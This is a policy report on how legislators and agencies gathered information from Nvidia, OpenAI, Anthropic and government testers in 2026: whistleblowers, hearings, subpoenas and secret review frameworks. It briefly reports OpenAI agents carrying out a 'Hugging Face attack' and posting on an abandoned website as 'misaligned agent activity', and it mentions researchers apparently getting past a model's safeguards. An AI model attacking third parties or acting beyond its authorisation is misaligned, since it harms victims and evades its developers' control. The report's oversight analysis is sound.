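Most frontier developers train their models on Nvidia chips, and US export controls bar the company from selling its most advanced ones to China. In late 2026 two House committees were investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. On 1 December the committees questioned Jensen Huang in private, under oath, for about 11 hours. Two days later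 he testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee.

Congressional questioning led Jensen Huang to stop denying that AI chips were being diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that in 2025, when he was not under oath, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December he said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December he went further and told the Senate committee's chair, Tim Scott, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

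This matters because Nvidia can no longer oppose tighter controls by arguing that nobody has shown a problem. It added little to what was known about smuggling, since the Justice Department had already brought criminal cases over smuggled Nvidia chips. Huang told Senator Elizabeth Warren that his earlier statement reflected his belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips, and he did not concede that he had lied.

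Jensen Huang made his admission about smuggling early in eleven hours of questioning. An index in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) places it on pages 14 to 16 of a 253-page transcript, which would be within the first 45 minutes if the pages took about equal time. The committee credits repeated follow-up questions, which a letter does not allow. The oath may have helped too, though by December 2026 there was so much evidence of smuggling that Huang might have stopped denying it anyway.

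Later in the interview, Jensen Huang gave information that a company's lawyers would be unlikely to put in a written reply. He said that he routinely deleted his messages, and that Alice Huang could have had access to his devices while he was in China. He also put Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed at "a few billion dollars", according to *Jensen Huang transcript shows 'a willful blindness', House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the evening of the interview, the committee had told the public that he did not know how much revenue Nvidia had earned from Megaspeed. Readers could correct that impression only because the committee published the transcript three days later.

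But Huang also said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, slightly more than one such answer per page. An oath does little to deter such answers, since a prosecutor would have to prove that he did remember. He repeatedly referred the committees to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whom they were due to interview the next day. When one witness doesn't know, a formal investigation lets the committee question someone who does, whereas lawmakers who send a letter have to accept whatever answer the company sends back.

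NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) notes that the public hearing drew out similar information. The hearing seems to have been more informative about why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The House committee reported that Huang could not recall the reason, but two days later he told Senator Mike Rounds that Nvidia stopped in June 2025, after its inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some of the boxes. Perhaps the first session had reminded him or made him ask his staff. If so, two sessions a few days apart may be more productive than one very long one.

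There is less to report on conduct. Huang told senators that Nvidia had created new posts to oversee compliance and national security, and had a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. Neither session led to the tool, which was already in use, or to Nvidia's decision to stop supplying Megaspeed, which it had made about a year and a half before. The new posts may be a response to the investigation. Huang also promised to share information about possible diversion of chips. Scott said his committee would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, which matters because Huang deletes his messages.

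The investigation is ongoing. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that one senator wants to subpoena Nvidia's directors, and that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. The two House chairs want Congress to pass an export control law before the end of the year.

Lawmakers could not easily repeat this with a frontier developer. Nvidia was already subject to export controls, which gave lawmakers a legal standard to use in questioning Huang. Members of both parties wanted answers, and those leading the questioning had the backing of committees. The suspicion of espionage, and an affair that Huang admitted, also drew more attention than AI model testing is ever likely to get.

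### Canada summons OpenAI

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. Employees had discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

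Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa, met them on 24 February and complained afterwards that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Within days, OpenAI promised to apply more flexible criteria when deciding whether to alert the police, to set up a direct contact with Canada's national police force and to get better at detecting banned users who return. It acknowledged that it would have reported the shooter's original account under the new criteria, and disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the first was banned.

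This is better evidence of influence than the American chatbot hearing. The minister rejected OpenAI's first answer, and almost at once the company made a specific change on the subject he had raised. The press and the victims' families were also pressing OpenAI, and it might have changed its criteria without the summons. But the meeting gave it something like a deadline, and the second account was a new fact that could be checked.

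Solomon was acting for the government, not a parliamentary committee, so this was not strictly a legislative inquiry. His position probably made him more persuasive, because ministers in Canada draft most of the bills that become law, and the justice minister had warned that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not. A member of the US Congress writing to the same company can rarely make such a threat credibly.

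The new criteria also have a drawback. If one flagged account in 1,000 belonged to someone who would go on to attack people, reporting every flagged account would send the police 999 mistaken reports for each correct one and expose many people's private conversations. To judge whether OpenAI has set the threshold well, Canadian officials would need to know how many accounts it now reports and how many of those the police found worth pursuing.

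## Who raises the alarm about AI companies, and what follows?

Current and former employees have raised the most influential alarms about AI companies, usually with the help of journalists. Companies have sometimes conceded within days. Congress has been slower, and its members have responded mostly with letters and public statements. The best-documented case concerns the agreements OpenAI made departing staff sign.

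### OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, refused to sign. This put nearly $2 million at risk for him, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

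OpenAI gave way quickly. On 23 May it sent former employees a memo releasing them from the promise, and Sam Altman said the company had also given up its right to cancel their equity, which he said it had never used. The first known contact from a senator's office came eight weeks later, so lawmakers cannot take credit for the main concession. OpenAI also gave up little if it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

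The memo did not free anyone from confidentiality agreements. On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". On 1 July a group of OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about a complaint they had filed there. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had:

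- banned criticism without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- made staff keep the agreements themselves secret
- made staff give up the rewards that the government pays to whistleblowers.

The second allegation is the most serious for oversight, because an employee who has to ask permission to report the company will probably not report it. The *Washington Post* published the story on 13 July.

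### What the letters from Congress added

On 19 and 29 July, Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records. When none arrived, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August. He requested copies of the revised agreements and asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. That was a good question, because a company that requires consent should have a record of the requests. But an answer of zero could have meant either that employees had nothing to report or that they were afraid to ask.

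Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan followed on 8 August with a letter that built on OpenAI's recent reply to Senator Schatz (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI had told Schatz about its "integrity line" for staff concerns. They asked how many reports the line had received since March, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it. OpenAI had also said that its handbook let staff report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or a signed agreement would prevail if the two conflicted.

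These questions were harder to evade than most of Schatz's, but there is no sign that they produced much information. OpenAI responded publicly to Grassley by saying it had voided the terms in May and had "since updated our documents accordingly", Press Herald reported. Neither office appears to have published a fuller reply.

The prospect of the letters may have had a small effect on OpenAI's conduct before they were sent. OpenAI told Schatz that it had written to employees again and updated its documents in July. That month, the SEC complaint became public, Grassley's staff first called and Schatz wrote. Any of these could have prompted the second message, or OpenAI may have been finishing what it had started in May. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, thought the Schatz group's requests were "not sufficient" to undo the fear that the agreements had created, according to Whistleblower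 Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). He wanted to know what OpenAI would do to become a company that welcomed oversight.

The SEC has announced no case against OpenAI over the agreements described in the complaint. It does not usually confirm or deny investigations, so it may have looked into the matter and closed it. The fact that OpenAI is a private company would not have prevented a case. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards, a practice the OpenAI whistleblowers also alleged.

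The clearest result in Congress was a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, including Schatz and Josh Hawley. The disclosures had shown them a specific problem that a law could fix.

### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade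 at more than 10%.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity there would have vested. By Bawn's test, giving up that equity is a reason to believe he meant what he wrote, but it is not evidence that he was right. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies.

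He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. His alarm was therefore a forecast by someone who knew the technology well, and a committee could check almost none of it.

Hawley took up the warning the next day, in the 9 September letter that opened his investigation of OpenAI. Axios reports that he wrote that three Anthropic researchers had just put the risk of human extinction above 10%. Kapko reports that he also promised to look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". But he gave OpenAI's own technical report as his reason for investigating, and his 16 questions were about the Hugging Face attack. He would probably have written much the same letter without Coxon's resignation, though it gave him a larger theme and a larger audience. It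 is also odd that he questioned OpenAI when the researchers who raised the alarm were at Anthropic.

The resignation added to pressure for legislation. A week later, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Neither effort had produced a law by early December. In October, Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) surveyed the main proposals in Congress and concluded that none would pass that year.

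Former insiders also became witnesses. Kokotajlo testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. In his opening remarks, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. He could explain how such companies work, but he had left OpenAI in 2024, so he had no inside knowledge of what its staff knew about the Hugging Face attack.

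Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered a package of bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also took part but could not say how large the risk was, Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. Their answer was still useful. By putting company representatives in the same hearing as their critics, lawmakers learned that four leading developers had no estimate they were prepared to defend in public.

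### What journalists can and cannot establish

Journalists can interview many insiders without naming them, which suits people who want to warn the public without losing their jobs. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Its reporters had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

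This many sources are harder to dismiss than one resignation, but readers cannot tell how many had seen test results and how many had heard about them from colleagues. If 24 people all read the same internal memo, their accounts amount to one piece of evidence. An anonymous source cannot testify, so a committee that wants to act on the story has to find its own witnesses or demand the documents.

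Members of Congress responded over the next day with statements. Senator Mark Kelly called for "independent examiners in these companies, now", and Schatz called it indefensible to leave the matter until next year (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to act, and Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. Mills reported no new letter, subpoena or hearing. None of the four could have issued a subpoena alone, but any of them could have asked both companies which unreleased models their own staff considered unsafe. A company could hardly answer that question by citing its published policy, though it might refuse to answer.

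### Outside evaluators and the staff who talk to them

Outside evaluators can examine material that journalists will not see, but only on terms the company accepts. OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could review after the Hugging Face attack. What the reviewers learned could still reach Congress. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three reviewers, was due to brief senators from both parties in private on 16 September, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

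Independent researchers can investigate without being invited, but they can find only what leaves a public trace. Researchers were able to find OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website because the agents had posted there. About three weeks after the episode became public, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". The researchers may deserve some credit for that, although senators and regulators were also pressing the company.

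At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's review. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but he regarded that communication as his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

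Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the three shared. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect, while the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details. Either way, employees who deal with evaluators now have a reason to share less. That could make future reviews less informative, since evaluators often need someone inside the company to explain what to ask for.

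Greg Casar called the firings "outrageous" and promised to demand answers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of October, he and 19 other House Democrats had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on a model in place until there was independent oversight. The letter had no more legal force than the ones Casar had sent in August.

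### Watchdogs that read the small print

Watchdog groups seldom have inside information, but they can compare what a company promised with what it published later. On that basis, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit, complained in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's safety framework required. Casar made the same complaint in his August letter. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards only for high-risk models that could also act on their own for long periods.

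Unlike most criticism of AI developers, this complaint rested on a legal standard. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But only the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue, and he has announced no case over the February release. On 1 October he subpoenaed OpenAI in a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. That inquiry may cover the release, but no public information connects it to the Midas Project's complaint.

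The Midas Project could show that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards, but it could not test OpenAI's claim that the model lacked the ability to work alone for long, because that would require access to the model. A watchdog can therefore identify the right question, but it needs an official with legal powers to get the answer.

In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and halt new commercial releases of its GPT models. By July the commission had opened an investigation and sent the company a 20-page demand for records. The demand dealt largely with false statements about people and with data security, so the commission had its own concerns and might have investigated even without the complaint. It did not halt any releases, and it has published no findings.

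Critics of AI companies can also face legal demands from them. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas to the Midas Project and several other nonprofits during the company's litigation with Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Answering a subpoena takes time and money that a group with a handful of staff could otherwise spend on reading safety reports.

### Whom the law protects

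| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law on AI, a security weakness, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the EU's AI Act |
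| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company | The employer or the authorities; the public only in limited cases |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in May 2025, not enacted | Reporting channel open since November 2025; legal protection since August 2026 |

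Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations of the law, so it does little for an employee who thinks a lawful product is dangerous. SB 53 and the federal bill both try to close this gap by covering serious dangers as well as violations. However, SB 53 sets a high threshold. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

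None of the people who spoke out publicly in 2026 is clearly covered by SB 53. Coxon posted his warning on X rather than reporting it to an authority. The three researchers had allegedly shared information with an outside safety group. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, pointed out that Californian whistleblowers are protected from dismissal only if they report to the government, the police or their own company. He knew of no law covering disclosures to private safety groups, and he doubted there should be one. His caution is understandable, because a broad right to give company secrets to any outside group would be easy to abuse. A narrower law could protect staff who answer questions from an evaluator the company has invited in.

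A third case shows how hard retaliation is to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. But harm to individual children would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, so she might not have qualified for this protection.

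The federal bill would help legislative inquiry most, because it names Congress as a body that employees may approach. SB 53 mentions only "a federal authority", which a court may or may not interpret to include a member of Congress. The bill would also stop companies from making staff waive its protections by contract. It was still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to broaden it. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

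AI company employees can report anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office through an encrypted channel, in any official EU language, and receive replies. EU legal protection for whistleblowers is most useful to people who work in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report but might find it hard to use European law against an American employer.

There is no public evidence yet that anyone has used these channels to report a frontier developer, but someone may have, since the channels are designed to keep reports confidential. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports he receives under SB 53. A count of zero would be worrying after a year with so many public warnings.

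### Are enough people speaking up?

Alarms arguably work unusually well in AI. Few industries have so many insiders warning the public about their own products. Skilled researchers can find new jobs easily, and the press is eager to hear from them. Hubinger publicly agreed with a departing colleague while still employed. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team, wrote in the *Atlantic* that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary.

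Most of these warnings, however, are opinions about where the industry is heading. Facts about particular models or incidents have come out much more slowly. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India as part of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. The public learned of this only in 2024, from a former employee, and Microsoft at first denied it.

In 2026, OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May, but the public first heard of the problem in mid-July, from Hugging Face, the victim. Warren and Trahan had described a similar delay two years earlier, writing that OpenAI's employees seemed to air safety concerns only after a product had been released.

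Equity and confidentiality agreements are likely causes of this delay. An employee can usually post an opinion about extinction without breaking a contract, because it reveals no company secrets, but describing a recent failed test would almost certainly break one. Coxon told Mills that he gave up equity to leave, but many of his colleagues would lose far more after several years at the company. Some may also have stayed silent because they trusted the company to fix the problem, or did not realise how serious it was.

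Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has urged people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. Those who do can speak more freely, but they will not see the next incident, and what they know goes out of date within months. A committee that wants more than general warnings should interview them soon after they leave, and ask which documents to request and who still has them.

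## Can lawmakers learn about AI companies from the agencies that test and restrict them?

In 2026 lawmakers learned a little from federal agencies about how the government was treating AI companies, and almost nothing about the companies themselves. Agencies should be a better source than that, because an agency that tests a developer's models or can restrict their release gets information that outsiders lack, and Congress has more power over an agency than over a company. The theory of fire-alarm oversight was written about Congress and agencies, but it assumes that outsiders can see an agency's decisions and complain about them, and the agencies made their main decisions about AI models in private.

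### What the agencies could see

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, they had to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. The order provides for nondisclosure terms and rules out compulsory licensing. It does not require anyone to report the results to Congress.

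The public had learned little from government testing before then either. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test their major models, but the agreements did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The institute's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published some findings, including an evaluation of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the unit. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the unit had been told to stop publishing, and asked them to let its research appear "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Published test results are a form of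 police-patrol oversight that takes Congress little effort, because the agency does the inspecting and legislators only have to read the results.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again by 1 July.

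The department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had applied to every foreign national in the world.

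The public learned about the order mostly from Anthropic, which announced it, and Bloomberg, which published a copy of the letter. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Amazon had warned the government that Amazon researchers might have found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic thought this warning had prompted the order. Six days after the order, the government had still given no official explanation.

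### Twelve questions for the Commerce Department

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick 12 questions, which Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on and who had done them. They also asked whether other developers' models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting.

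Congress would have learned a lot about both Anthropic's models and the department's reasoning from a full answer to these questions. No reply appears to be public. The department relaxed the controls on the day of the deadline, but Anthropic's technical staff had been meeting officials since the week of the letter, and there is no evidence that the letter made a difference.

Some answers came at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July, where members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. That clearly answered one of the 12 questions. He also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was the job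 of the department's AI testing centre. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

Judging by that account, Kessler touched on about five of the 12 questions and gave a clearly new fact in answer to one. The committee could have learned more about the models from someone at the testing centre.

When a member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary process, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The executive order rules out compulsory licensing, but a developer that heard that answer would have good reason to treat the framework as compulsory.

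The hearing also shows that Congress can get an agency head to appear more easily than a company executive, but that the agency may still not act on lawmakers' letters. Meta's executives and Sam Altman stayed away when Senator Hawley invited them. Kessler could hardly do the same, because his bureau wanted its enforcement budget raised from $122 million to $301 million. But a Republican member complained that the bureau had not acted on a letter about other technology risks that four committee chairs from the majority party had sent nine months earlier.

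### The companies read the framework first

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but it would not reveal the contents or say who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it the next day with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and said they would not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested changes in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).

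Also on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting AI models. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they made nine requests, including for the standards for deciding that a model is dangerous, the legal authority for restricting it, and the process for a company to appeal. They addressed the letter to six officials and asked which agencies and officials were responsible for these decisions, which suggests that they did not know. They gave the administration 30 days to reply and said that part of the answer could be classified.

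Two days later, Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about models that companies use internally but have not released. The letter, reproduced in his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), asked what information about these models mattered most for public safety and how well companies protected them from theft. It also requested a staff briefing within 60 days. OpenAI and Anthropic left Greg Casar's questions about internal models largely unanswered that month, so an agency with access to such models would have been a valuable second source. However, the framework was designed around models that a developer plans to release, so agencies may not have known much about the others.

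*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked on 5 October who had influenced the unpublished framework. According to a Chinese-language news report by 李, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, they requested records of officials' meetings with technology companies, earlier drafts of the order, and the companies' answers to a 31-item government questionnaire. They also asked what the tests measure and what happens when a model fails. The deadline was 19 October.

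Congress could settle a June disagreement about how the order changed by reading its drafts. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent at a hearing that the order was a "watered-down" version of one he had seen. FedScoop reports that Bessent said the only change was to the deadline for setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Warren and Blumenthal cited press reports of a much larger change. According to those reports, a May draft required a 60-day government assessment and let officials block a dangerous model, but these provisions were dropped after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. Bessent may have been comparing the order with a later draft.

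None of these letters seems to have received a public reply. Officials may have answered some privately or in a classified setting, and legislators could not talk about a classified answer. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had a copy.

### What a lawsuit brought out

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The Office of the National Cyber Director refused that request in full on 30 October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing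 Framework*.

The refusal was still informative, because the government had to list what it was withholding and give its reasons. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority
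- 28 messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared for early access to a model.

The dates show that officials were choosing who could use unreleased models five weeks before they finished the framework. Lawmakers' letters are not known to have produced any fact about the framework that is as specific and checkable. A lawsuit, unlike a letter, forces an agency to account for each document.

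The government relied on the Freedom of Information Act to refuse a nonprofit's request, but the act states that its exemptions do not authorize withholding information from Congress. The Justice Department interprets this as protecting only requests from committees and their chairs, so members of the minority have roughly the same rights under the act as anyone else.

### Is the secrecy justified?

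The government's strongest argument against disclosure is security. Detailed test results could show attackers what a model can do and which safeguards fail. With a list of organisations that have early access, foreign spies would know where to look for an unreleased model. The government claimed in its October letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

Commercial confidentiality is also a reason to withhold the same list, because officials compiled it from developers' customer lists. The government also wants to protect legal advice and internal discussion, a common reason for withholding drafts.

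Companies may also be more candid if they trust the government to keep their secrets, especially when taking part is voluntary. Suppose a developer would tell an agency 80 useful facts in confidence, but only 20 if it expected Congress to see them. If the agency passes on 5 of the 80, secrecy means that the agency learns 60 more facts and Congress learns 15 fewer. This may improve public safety if the agency uses the information well, but Congress has little means of checking whether it does.

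None of these arguments is a strong reason to hide the rules themselves. The government could publish which models qualify for review, how long a review lasts and how a developer can appeal without revealing companies' secrets. Secrecy may even reduce cooperation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that companies not briefed on the framework would stay out because they knew too little about it. In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), acknowledged that there might be good reasons to withhold some parts.

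Lawmakers' main objection is that private letters to single companies escape scrutiny. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, complained that such letters were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Outsiders can object to a proposed public rule, but often only the recipient can raise the alarm about a private letter, and a company that depends on the agency's goodwill may prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic did speak up, but it had little choice because its customers had already lost access.

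Secrecy also makes unfair treatment hard to detect. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and some observers suspected that the government had singled it out. The House members asked for a comparison of the government's tests of Anthropic's models with its tests of OpenAI's, which would help settle whether it had. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then put them into law.

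### Did Congress learn more than by writing to the companies?

Congress probably learned less about AI companies from the agencies than from the companies themselves. OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to Casar at least pointed to detailed public reports on what the models had done, while Kessler's testimony contained no specific information about what Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could do. The testimony was useful for showing how the government had made its decision and how it might treat the next developer.

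The agencies have had far more effect on AI companies' conduct than Congress has. One letter from the Commerce Department took two leading models offline around the world within hours, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. No oversight letter from Congress has had a similar effect. But there is no evidence that lawmakers' questions influenced the administration's choices in either case.

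Agencies may become a better source in 2027. In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their recent security incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The law that keeps such documents confidential makes an exception for committees of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees and their subpoenas from 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee chair could then ask the commission for records that the companies did not give Casar. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, so he may not be eager to help.

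## Do legal powers to compel disclosure get better information than requests?

Legal powers have revealed important facts that companies would not volunteer, but they work slowly and only on people whom a court or official can reach. The best example is the Senate's investigation of the classified-advertising site Backpage from 2015 to 2017. Agencies have used similar powers on OpenAI since 2023 but have published very little of what they obtained, so there is much less evidence about frontier developers.

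The table compares the main powers with an ordinary letter.

| Instrument | Who must answer | What they must give | Cost of a false or missing answer | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
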